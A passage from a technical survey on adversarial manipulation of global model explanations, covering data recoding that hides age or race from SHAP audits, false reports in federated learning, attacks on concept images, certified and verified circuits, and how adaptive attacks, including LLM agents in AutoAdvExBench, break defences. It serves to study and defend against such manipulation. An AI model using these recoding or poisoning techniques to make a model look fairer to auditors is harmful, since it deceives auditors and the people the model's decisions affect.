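A company can also supply every record but change how the records represent people. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to the approval probability for each year of age. With a 45-year-old as the baseline, a 30-year-old gets an age score of −0.15. If the lender groups ages and gives everyone under 50 the group's typical age of 40, both are recorded as 40 and the score is 0.

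Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied this kind of recoding in US census data. For one person, sorting ages into 12 equally wide groups lowered the size of the age score from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first to fifth in importance. They also searched for group boundaries that made age look as unimportant as possible while the scores still added up to the model's original decision for most people. With two to seven age groups, the scores did so for 89% to 95% of people when the model predicted income and 94% to 97% when it predicted public health insurance. On the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero and preserved 98% of the decisions.

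They did not develop a technical defence, but they recommend that audits also cover how companies prepare their data. SHAP scores are based on the model's outputs for the records that the auditor receives, and recoding tends to change those outputs. The auditor could check for recoding by running the model on each record and comparing the result with the list of original outputs. Comparing exact probabilities would make this check much more sensitive than comparing yes/no decisions, most of which stay the same. A commitment to the original records before the audit would also prevent the company from recoding them later.

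### False reports in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Nobody can sample from all the data, so a global explanation has to combine the participants' reports of which features matter. A dishonest participant can send a false report. Researchers call this attribution poisoning.

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combines participants' feature-importance reports by taking the median for each feature. Suppose five honest participants report importances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 for a feature, and three dishonest ones report 1. The dishonest reports raise the mean from 0.03 to 0.39, but the median only from 0.03 to 0.045. As long as most participants are honest, the median stays within the range of honest reports.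 Attackers can still shift it within that range, so they have more room when honest participants disagree.

The xFedAlign method also limits the size of each report, keeps only its most important features and adds noise. The researchers tested it on images of handwritten digits with eight participants. The attackers exaggerated the importance of a fixed group of pixels, and the researchers measured how much of the list of the 128 most important pixels changed.

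| Share of dishonest participants | Change when the server averages reports | Change with xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 38% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 38% | 21% |
| 40% | 38% | 38% |

The method worked well with up to 20% dishonest participants, but by this measure it had no advantage at 40%. The percentages are approximate, since 10% of eight participants is less than one. Wasif and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about the median could send less extreme reports that favour pixels just outside the top 128, where small changes can alter the list.

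The defence may also conflict with privacy. Participants send their reports through secure aggregation, which is meant to show the server only a total or average. The server can't calculate a median from either, so it would have to see the individual reports or use a more elaborate protocol to compute the median without seeing them.

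## Certifying a summary by voting over random subsamples

A median protects a federated summary because a minority of false reports cannot outvote the honest ones. An analyst with a single dataset can set up a similar vote by drawing many random subsamples, computing the explanation from each, and keeping the parts on which nearly all agree. If only a few rows are bad, many subsamples won't contain any of them, so an attacker can't influence those votes. This idea leads to a certificate, a proof that an output cannot change under any perturbation up to a stated size.

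### Randomized smoothing

The technique comes from work on image classifiers, which can give the wrong label after a tiny, well-chosen change to a photograph. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a label with a large majority keeps its majority. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the top label wins a share p of the votes, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the limit is about 0.82.

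*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended this to models that label every pixel of an image. One unstable pixel would prevent a guarantee for the whole image, so the method abstains on any pixel whose top label doesn't get more than a chosen share τ of the votes.

Random deletion can be applied to a list of records, where adding Gaussian noise makes no sense. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses it to protect malware detectors that read a program as a sequence of bytes. It deletes each byte with a fixed probability, classifies what is left, and repeats this to get a vote. Within the certified limit, no attack that inserts, deletes or replaces bytes can succeed, even if the attacker knows the model and the scheme and has unlimited computing power. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9%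 for an ordinary detector, and the median certificate covered 137 edited bytes.

### Voting on circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies random deletion to the data used to find a circuit. For example, researchers might look for a network's crocodile circuit by running a discovery algorithm on 50 photographs of crocodiles. Replacing a few of the photographs can produce quite a different circuit.

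The method deletes each photograph with probability p_del, runs the discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. Let p_u be the probability that a run selects component u, which may be a neuron or a connection. The method certifies u as inside the circuit if p_u is above τ, as outside it if 1 − p_u is above τ, and otherwise abstains. The certified circuit consists of the components certified as inside.

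Suppose an attacker replaces r photographs. A run uses none of the replacements with probability p_del^r, and in that case the original dataset could have produced the same subsample with the same probability. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p_del^r of the runs, which is also a limit on the total variation distance between the old and new subsamples. This gives

new p_u ≥ old p_u − (1 − p_del^r).

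Adding or removing photographs cannot do more damage than replacing them. A component that started above τ therefore keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least ½. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ at 0.95, the radius depends on the deletion rate as follows.

| Deletion rate | Photographs left from 50, on average | Certified radius |
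|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 1 edit |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 edits |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 59 edits |

A stricter threshold doesn't help much. At a deletion rate of 0.6, even a component that every run selects could be selected in only 0.6² = 0.36 of runs after two edits.

The last row also shows that a large radius can be meaningless. Fifty-nine edits are more than enough to replace all 50 photographs. The radius can be this large because most runs (0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%) receive no photographs, so the algorithm's output for an empty dataset wins the vote. Like a constant explanation, this result is stable because it hardly depends on the data. A large radius is informative only if the dataset is large enough for a typical subsample to contain several examples.

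### What the proof guarantees

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged for every dataset within the radius, and their theorem is that each component certified as in or out keeps that status. The proof in their appendix shows only the weaker result that the component's probability of inclusion stays on the same side of one half.

Suppose each run selects a neuron with probability 0.96, the deletion rate is 0.6, and the attacker replaces one photograph. The probability can then fall to 0.56. This is still a majority, but it is below the threshold of 0.95, so the method abstains and the neuron leaves the certified circuit, even though the attack is within the certified radius of one edit.

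In the worst case, one edit could empty the circuit. This could happen if a photograph produced scores so extreme that it determined which neurons the algorithm selected in every run that included it. It would be in 40% of runs, so every neuron in the old circuit could fall to about 0.6 and drop out, while the neurons it favours would reach only about 0.4. It is unknown whether any real photograph could do this. The circuit can also gain components, because a neuron at 0.90 could rise above 0.95 after an edit, and the theorem does not cover components on which the method abstained.

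The proof guarantees that a component certified as in the circuit cannot become certified as out of it within the radius r, and that a simple majority vote would still include it. This helps an auditor who suspects tampering. If a neuron passes the threshold on the file the auditor received, it would also get a majority of the votes on the clean file, provided the two files differ by at most r edits.

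Guaranteeing that a component stays above τ after the edits would require its original share to exceed τ + 1 − p_del^r. With τ at 0.95, this is impossible for even one edit unless the deletion rate exceeds 0.95. At a rate of 0.99, the guarantee would cover at most 5 edits instead of 59, and only for components that more than 99.9% of runs select.

Fischer and colleagues' theorem about pixels also goes from a majority to a decision at τ, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* states its guarantee in the same form. In that paper's maps, a certified pixel can't switch from important to unimportant after a small change to the image, but it can become undecided.

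These statements hold with a chosen level of confidence, because the analyst estimates the probabilities from a finite number of runs. Anani and colleagues use 99.9% and correct for testing many components at once. For a ResNet-101 image classifier with 3,840 candidate neurons, a neuron must appear in at least 982 of 1,000 runs to pass the 0.95 threshold.

### Tests on image and language models

In their main experiments, Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 50 photographs per class. The deletion rate was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, so the radius was one edit. To test the crocodile circuit, for example, they set every neuron outside it to zero and counted how often the remaining network recognized crocodiles. The baseline was the same discovery algorithm without voting.

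| Test photographs | Full network | Baseline circuit | Certified circuit | Neurons kept, baseline → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% → 34% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% → 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual contexts and poses) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 70% → 42% |
| ImageNet-O (objects from other categories) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 70% → 42% |

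The certified circuits are smaller and score higher on every dataset, but the scores are hard to interpret. The ImageNet accuracy was measured on the same photographs used to find the circuits. Each accuracy is also the best from a range of circuit sizes, with the size chosen separately for each test set.

More seriously, each circuit is tested only on images from its own class, so a network that always output "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. This may explain how part of a network can score 0.94 on photographs where the whole network scores 0.07. Anani and colleagues describe ImageNet-O as showing objects outside the network's list of categories, so a score of 0.98 there suggests that the circuits output their own class even when it is absent. Testing the crocodile circuit on photographs of other classes would show whether it can distinguish crocodiles from anything else.

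The improvement also depends on how the discovery algorithm scores neurons. The table uses a gradient-based relevance score. When the algorithm used average activation instead, voting raised accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.82 on ImageNet and from 0.20 to 0.36 on ImageNet-A. For ViT-B/16, a transformer image model, the best certified and baseline accuracies differed by at most about two points on every dataset.

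For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, the components were connections instead of neurons. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Rachel gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the story. The baseline circuits already answered all the ordinary test prompts correctly, so the only improvement voting could make on those prompts was to use smaller circuits. Voting reduced the share of connections in the circuit from 30% to 13% on this task, from 20% to 12.5% on a harder version, and from 4% to 1% on a task about consecutive years. On prompts with added distractions, accuracy on the harder version rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

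The language certificates have radii of 8 to 59 edits, but the largest ones come from a deletion rate of 0.99 on only 100 prompts, which leaves 37% of subsamples empty. A connection can then reach 85% or more of the votes only if the algorithm selects it even without any prompts, or if the software replaces empty subsamples, which would invalidate the formula. With τ at 0.95, the radius would fall from 59 replaced prompts to 33, because each run would be more likely to contain a replaced prompt.

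Larger datasets avoid this problem. With 1,000 photographs per class and a radius of 59, the certified image circuits still beat the baseline on all five datasets. With 50 photographs, accuracy fell noticeably at radii of 11 and 59.

Anani and colleagues computed each photograph's scores once and reused them in every subsample, so running the discovery algorithm 1,000 times took 2.4 seconds per class instead of about 1,000 seconds. A single ordinary run took 1 second.

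They also compared the certified circuits with circuits chosen by simple majority over the same 1,000 runs. The circuits at the strict threshold τ were much more accurate, but the proof covers only membership of the majority circuit.

### Edited examples and natural shifts

The certificate in the image experiments covers a change to only one photograph, but the natural shifts change all of them. Blurring 50 photographs, even slightly, counts as 50 edits. Most of these tests also apply a fixed circuit to new photographs, so they measure something closer to robust fidelity than to the output stability that the certificate covers. The high scores on shifted data are empirical results, and no proof guarantees them.

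In one experiment, Anani and colleagues did measure output stability under large shifts, by rerunning the discovery on each shifted dataset and comparing the new circuits with the originals. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than baseline circuits did, although the results on ImageNet-O varied widely for both. Another test measured only the chance variation in the vote. They repeated the vote 40 times on the same photographs with different random deletions, and pairs of circuits for the same class shared an average of 97% of their combined neurons.

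### Verifying a fixed circuit

A guarantee against small changes to every image needs another method. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use neural network verification, in which software proves that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ for any image within a small distance of the reference images.

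The algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It makes each removal permanent only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network throughout the region. The comparison baseline is the same algorithm, except that it checks agreement only on sampled images.

| Images | Sample-checked circuits that agree throughout the region | Components, sample-checked → verified | Time per verified circuit |
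|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits agree with the network throughout the region, and are only slightly larger than the sample-checked ones. The sample-checked circuits took less than a second each, but most failed somewhere close to the images on which they had passed.

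Hadad and colleagues also address the arbitrary values, usually zeros or averages, that researchers assign to the rest of the network to run a circuit alone during circuit discovery. When those values could be anything the network produces on inputs from the region, circuits found this way passed in only 33% to 63% of cases, while verified circuits passed in every case.

These proofs establish robust fidelity, because they show that a fixed circuit continues to match the network when the inputs change. They don't show that another set of reference images would lead to the same circuit, and whoever chooses the images also chooses the region. The two methods could in principle be combined by running Hadad and colleagues' algorithm on each random subsample. But if each run took 50 minutes, 1,000 runs would take over a month for one circuit. Verification is also limited to small networks for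 now, while voting works with any model the discovery algorithm can run on.

### Attacks on concept examples

Small changes to every example are a practical threat to another kind of global explanation. TCAV, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), measures how much a concept such as stripes helps a network recognize a class such as zebras. The analyst collects images with and without stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for the two sets. The direction from the activations for images without stripes towards those for images with stripes represents the concept. TCAV then measures how the network's score for "zebra" changes when the activations for zebra photographs move in that direction.

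Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the concept images by changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, so that the network's activations for the stripe images moved towards those for unrelated images. In one layer, the effect of stripes on the zebra score fell from 0.69 to 0.29, and in another from 0.90 to 0.39. Random noise reduced the effect only to 0.61 and 0.62. The attack also worked in the other direction, making images of corgis appear important for recognizing honeycombs.

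The attacker doesn't need access to the exact network being explained. Images altered to mislead TCAV on one network also lowered the scores on two networks with different architectures, in all but one of the layers tested. The same images disrupted a method that generates pictures of what a neuron responds to. Analysts often share and reuse concept images, so one altered collection could affect many explanations.

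A vote over random subsets could certify a conclusion such as "stripes make zebras more likely" against a few replaced images, but it would not stop this attack because Brown and Kvinge altered all 40. A defender could instead check the files against a trusted copy, as long as the original images had not been tampered with.

An attacker can also exploit the images without the concept, because analysts choose them rather arbitrarily. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, analyse versions of the method in which the concept's direction is the average activation for concept images minus the average for the others. Suppose the average activations for stripe images add 1 to the zebra score, and those for the other images add 0.4. Moving from the second average to the first then raises the score by 0.6. If an attacker picks other images whose average activations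 add 1.3, the same move lowers the score by 0.3, and stripes seem to count against zebras.

Schnoor and colleagues also calculate how much the direction varies by chance. The variance shrinks as the number of images grows, but a larger collection doesn't help if someone has chosen all of it to mislead. They demonstrate a worst-case attack that adjusts the direction rather than any images, and leave a general study of robustness to future work.

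### Stable rules and rankings

The deletion certificate applies beyond circuits to any yes/no statement that an algorithm derives from a dataset, such as "this rule is in the summary" or "missed payments rank first". However, it can be much weaker than a bound designed for a particular summary.

In the earlier file of 1,000 applicants, the direct bound guaranteed that missed payments would stay ranked above income if 14 rows were replaced. Suppose an auditor forms each subsample by deleting 80% of the rows at random, and every applicant's income score has a magnitude of 0.13. Missed payments then rank first in about 98% of subsamples, which passes the threshold of 0.95, but the certificate covers only two edits. The direct bound is stronger because it relies on importance being an average, while voting requires no assumptions about the algorithm.

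Researchers used votes over subsamples to stabilize rules long before anyone used them to certify circuits. SIRUS (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) grows many decision trees on random resamples of the data, turns their branches into rules and keeps the rules that appear most often. On records of 887 Titanic passengers, it produced seven short rules, such as one that gives men a survival rate of 19% and women 74%. When the researchers left out a different tenth of the data each time, two of the resulting lists shared five to six rules on average. SIRUS predicts outcomes directly, but an analyst could fit it to a black box's outputs to get a surrogate.

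SIRUS's theory assumes that the rows are independent random draws from one population, so its stability guarantee covers random variation in the data but not changes made by an adversary. The deletion certificate doesn't apply either, because SIRUS chooses its possible cut-off points from the full dataset before it resamples, so a bad row can influence even trees whose resamples exclude it. The resamples may also be too large. If each one draws as many rows as the file contains, with replacement, a given row is left out of only about 37% of them. One bad row could then change the votes of the trees built from the other 63%, which is enough to overturn a unanimous vote.

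Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, introduced, applies the same idea to choosing features. It runs a selection algorithm on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that appear in more than a share π of the runs. If each run selects q of d features, the expected number of irrelevant features that get through is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)d).

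With 10 of 200 features selected per run and π at 0.9, the limit is 0.625. The proof requires the irrelevant features to be interchangeable, meaning the algorithm doesn't tend to prefer some of them over others. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) removes this requirement by instead limiting the number of selected features that the algorithm would rarely choose on a random half of the data. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) applies stability selection to boosting and points out that the limit can be greater than one because it applies to an expected number of errors. All of these limits concern chance in a random sample.

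Werner (2021), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, defines a breakdown point as the smallest share of rows or cells an attacker must alter to make the method select none of the relevant features. With 100 features and one outcome column, altering about 1% of the cells can be enough, because the attacker can overwrite the outcomes. An auditor summarizing a black box could undo that particular attack by querying the model again.

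Werner finds that keeping a fixed number of top-ranked features is generally more robust than keeping every feature above a threshold. For example, if one bad row appears in half of the subsamples, it could lower a relevant feature's share of the votes from 100% to 50%, which is below any threshold over one half. But it could raise an irrelevant feature's share from 0% to at most 50%, so the relevant feature would still rank at least as high.

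He also proposes discarding the runs that fit their own subsamples worst, since those subsamples are likely to contain the most bad data. This often helped in simulations, and he recommends it when contamination is probably low but not zero. However, it is a heuristic, and an attacker who knew about it could plant rows that the selection algorithm fits easily.

SHAP and LIME rankings also vary because both methods usually estimate their scores from random samples. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests how many of the top positions are reliable despite this noise. With a 5% error rate, it could not confirm even the top-ranked SHAP feature for more than a quarter of the inputs, although in the best case it confirmed the top six. These tests concern local explanations and cover only sampling noise. Drawing more samples would settle more of the rankings, but they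 would still depend on whoever chose the reference data.

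## How far the defences have been tested

Only two of the 21 entries in Baniecki and Biecek's table of defences concern global explanations: ROPE, and the knockoff imputation that Blesch and colleagues proposed for SHAP and SAGE. The table is incomplete, since it omits the test for fairwashed rule summaries that Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2022, and one of its entries is a user study rather than a defence. But the survey still shows a gap between attacks and defences. Its table of attacks lists 25 works, of which five target global explanations, and four of these change the data behind the explanation. The table of defences lists up to two attacks that each defence might stop, and none of these four is among them.

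Later reviews have not filled this gap for global explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks and defences for methods that explain one input at a time, and also found defences scarce. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, added a defence based on adversarial training, but it too protects local feature scores. The newer defences of global explanations, such as the bounds on feature-effect curves and the certified circuits, came from separate papers.

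Noppel and Wressnegger point out that protection against one attacker can help another. A defence that keeps explanations from changing, for example, helps an attacker who wants to change a prediction without changing its explanation. Global explanations have a similar problem. If no edit to five of 1,000 records can change a lender's summary, five dishonest records have no effect, but neither do five honest ones that reveal a fault in the model. A test that rewards only stability would not detect this drawback.

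### Why passing a fixed attack proves little

An adaptive attack is designed against a finished defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence and obeys only the limits its designers stated. A fixed attack is one that already existed, or that the designers chose without looking for weak points in their defence.

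One defence for image classifiers, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Attacks on classifiers usually follow the gradient, but this encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its designers built their own attack for the encoded images and trained the network to resist it. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

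Athalye and colleagues ran the encoded network as usual but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when calculating gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. There was already a sign of trouble in the original results, where attack images made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, further than direct attacks did, although an attacker who knows the network should do better than one who doesn't. Of nine defences without proofs that the same conference accepted in 2018, seven relied on obscuring the gradient. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

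Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, they broke all 13 recent defences they examined. Many designers had reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

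One of the 13 defences resembles the statistical checks that an auditor might use. It adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores, with and without noise, looked like those of an ordinary image of another class, and the detector caught none of them. An attacker can try the same kind of search against any check that computes a known statistic.

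Defences backed by proofs hold up better, but only against changes within the size the proof covers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training and randomized smoothing as defences that have withstood adaptive attacks on classifiers. It adds that the changes covered by smoothing certificates are typically smaller than the changes people fail to notice. An attacker can therefore exceed the certified size without being noticed. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which defeats certified classifiers with changes larger than the certificate covers that still look natural.

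Adaptive attacks used to require a specialist, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that they could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with agents built on language models. Its agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, though a stronger model raised the second figure to 21%. Language models have since improved greatly, so these figures probably understate what such agents can do now. A researcher who proposes a defence of global explanations could at least use an agent to attack it before publication.

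### The evidence for each defence

The table below covers the defences discussed in earlier sections, except those meant only for chance variation. "Own team" means the people who proposed the defence also wrote the proof or ran the test. A blank cell means they reported no evidence of that kind.

| Defence | What it protects | Against what | Proof | Natural shifts | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
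|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE, by Lakkaraju and colleagues | Fidelity of rule sets and linear summaries | Limited changes to features | | Own team | | |
| Curve bounds, by Baniecki and colleagues | Height of feature-effect curves | Shifts of limited total variation distance | Own team | | Own team | |
| Group comparison, by Shamsabadi and colleagues | Honesty of rule summaries about group gaps | A flattering choice of summary | | | Own team | Own team: partly failed |
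| Knockoffs, by Blesch and colleagues | SHAP and SAGE scores | A second model for artificial inputs | | | Own team | Own team: held |
| Query checks, by Carmichael and Scheirer | LIME and SHAP scores | A second model for artificial inputs | | | Own team | |
| SHLIME, by Chauhan and colleagues | Combined LIME and SHAP scores | A second model for artificial inputs | | | Own team | |
| Mixed records, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Decisions to drop a feature | Any model, even a deceptive one | Own team | | | |
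| Output tests, by Laberge and colleagues | Global Shapley values | Hand-picked baselines | | | Attack's designers | Attack's designers: failed |
| Input and output tests, by Lafargue and colleagues | A fairness ratio | Hand-picked samples | | | | Attack's designers: partly failed |
| ExpProof, by Yadav and colleagues | Computation of LIME scores | A swapped model or false calculation | Own team | | | |
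| xFedAlign, by Wasif and colleagues | Pooled importance rankings | False reports from a minority | | | Own team | |
| Certified circuits, by Anani and colleagues | Majority vote on each component | A few edited examples | Own team | Own team | | |
| Verified circuits, by Hadad and colleagues | Agreement of a fixed circuit with its network | Small changes to every image | Own team | | | |

Only four defences have faced an adaptive attack, and three of them failed at least partly. Knockoffs withstood an attack that retrained the detector on knockoff records, but the attack kept the same two-model design. The defence failed in both rows where the attack's designers ran the test. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit the history of image classifiers, where outside teams found weaknesses that the defences' designers had missed.

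The natural-shift column has two entries, and neither provides much evidence about an opponent. Moving from one state's bail records to another's tests a single shift, which nobody chose for the damage it would do. Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested ROPE on synthetic shifts and random noise, but they did not search for the shift that would hurt a finished summary most. Their proofs concern the quantity ROPE minimizes and do not certify any particular summary. A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by searching for the worst permitted shift against each of two finished summaries, one from ROPE and one from MUSE, and comparing their fidelity.

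A missing attack test matters less where a theorem limits what the attacker can do. No search can move a partial-dependence curve past its proven bound, so the attacks that Baniecki and colleagues ran on such curves show only how far one search can move them.

Attacks on the certified circuits would be more informative. An attacker limited to one photograph could search for an edit that makes many components fall below the strict threshold, which the proof doesn't rule out. Another attacker could alter every photograph slightly, as Brown and Kvinge did with concept images, putting the attack outside the certificate's range. No defence in the table has both a proof and an adaptive test.

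### A test that would count

The designers of a defence should fix all its settings and publish the code before the test begins. The attacker then gets everything, including the thresholds of any statistical check, except the outcomes of random draws, such as which rows a voting defence will delete. Athalye and colleagues also allow defenders to keep these outcomes secret.

The attacker's budget should state how many records the attacker may replace, how far the values may move, and whether every record must belong to a real person. It should not limit computing time to a few thousand steps, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.

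Movement and falsehood need separate scores. Suppose an attacker replaces 20 of a lender's 1,000 records, and the tester compares the summaries before and after on the original, unaltered applicants:

| Method | Outputs that change | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule set | 12% | 95% | 86% |
| Defended rule set | 3% | 91% | 90% |
| Always "approve" | 0% | 60% | 60% |

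The constant summary scores best on movement but is useless. On a fixed set of applicants, fidelity can't fall by more than the share of outputs that change, so limiting movement also limits the new errors the attacker can introduce, but not the errors that were there from the start. To test a defence of robust fidelity, the tester keeps the summary fixed and measures its fidelity on the data the attacker chose.

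Importance scores and effect curves don't predict individual outputs, so the tester needs another way to tell whether they are false. One way is to build models whose workings are known. If a model uses only race, for example, the tester can record whether the attack moves race out of first place in the importance ranking. The tester should also include legitimate changes that ought to alter the explanation, such as retraining the model so that it starts to use race, because a defence that hides those changes has failed even if it resists attacks well.

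Testing a defence with several attacks is better than using one, but averaging each attack's results separately can understate the defence's weakness. Suppose the first attack changes 20% of outputs on one dataset and none on another, while the second does the reverse. Each averages 10%, but an attacker who can choose between them changes 20% on both datasets. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each case before averaging.

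A weak search for attacks can make any defence look strong, but several checks can expose the weakness. A larger attack budget should do more damage, and a guided search should beat random guessing. An attack with no budget limit should almost always succeed. For a global explanation, no limit means the attacker can replace the whole dataset. If the explanation still doesn't change, either the search is poor or the explanation method hardly uses the data.

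Tests of defences for global explanations also need more repetition than tests for local ones. A test set of 10,000 images gives 10,000 chances to attack a local explanation, but one model and one dataset give a single global summary. To learn how often the defence fails, the tester has to repeat the attack over many models, datasets and random seeds. The tester also has to compare the results with those for unaltered samples of the same size, since some of the change in the explanation would have happened by chance.

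### Finding the smallest harmful shift

A method from Monteiro and Loubes could supply one of the attacks, though not in the form in which they used it. They describe their aim as finding the worst or most influential distribution within a Wasserstein distance. Their main theorem solves a different problem. It fixes a target, such as an average age of 50, and finds the distribution closest to the data that meets it:

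minimize W₂²(P, Q), subject to 𝔼ₚ[Φ(x)] = t.

Q is the original data, P is the altered data, and W₂² is the smallest mean squared distance the records must move to turn Q into P. Φ is the quantity whose average must reach t.

In the experiments, Φ was usually a single feature. Raising the average capital gain in US census data brought the ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions closer to 1, so the same model looked fairer. This shows such shifts can distort an audit, but the experiments did not measure how far any summary moved. The shift was also not the worst one for the fairness ratio, because the method ignored gender when it moved people.

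With a different choice of Φ, the same theorem can be used to attack an explanation. If Φ is f(60,000, R), the prediction that partial dependence averages at an income of 60,000, the method looks for the closest reference data that give the curve a chosen height at that income. If Φ is the difference between the predictions at 60,000 and 20,000, it looks for the closest data that make the curve rise by a chosen amount between those incomes.

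For a smooth model, the solution moves each record by

x − y = (λ/2) ∇Φ(x),

where y is the original record, x is the altered one, and λ is a number chosen so that the average reaches its target. Records move furthest where the prediction is most sensitive. Suppose the prediction at 60,000 rises by 0.2 for each unit of another feature among half the applicants and doesn't depend on that feature among the rest. To raise the curve by 0.05, the attacker can move the sensitive half by 0.5 each and leave the others alone. The Wasserstein distance is √(0.5 × 0.5²), or about 0.35. Moving everybody by 0.5 would have the same effect on the curve but a distance of 0.5.

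An average of SHAP scores also fits this form if the baselines are fixed. So does the average mismatch between a fixed summary and the model, which would directly test robust fidelity. With yes/no outputs, the mismatch jumps from 0 to 1, so the formula above doesn't apply. The attacker would instead look for the mismatch nearest to each applicant and move the closest applicants first. A refitted rule set is harder to attack this way because the new rules depend on the whole dataset and are not an average over its rows.

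The tester would still have to check that the altered records are realistic, because a small Wasserstein distance doesn't stop the method from giving a 20-year-old 15 years of driving experience. For complicated models, Monteiro and Loubes suggest gradient descent, which may stop before it finds the smallest shift. Any harmful dataset it finds proves a weakness, but failing to find one within the budget doesn't prove that the summary is safe.
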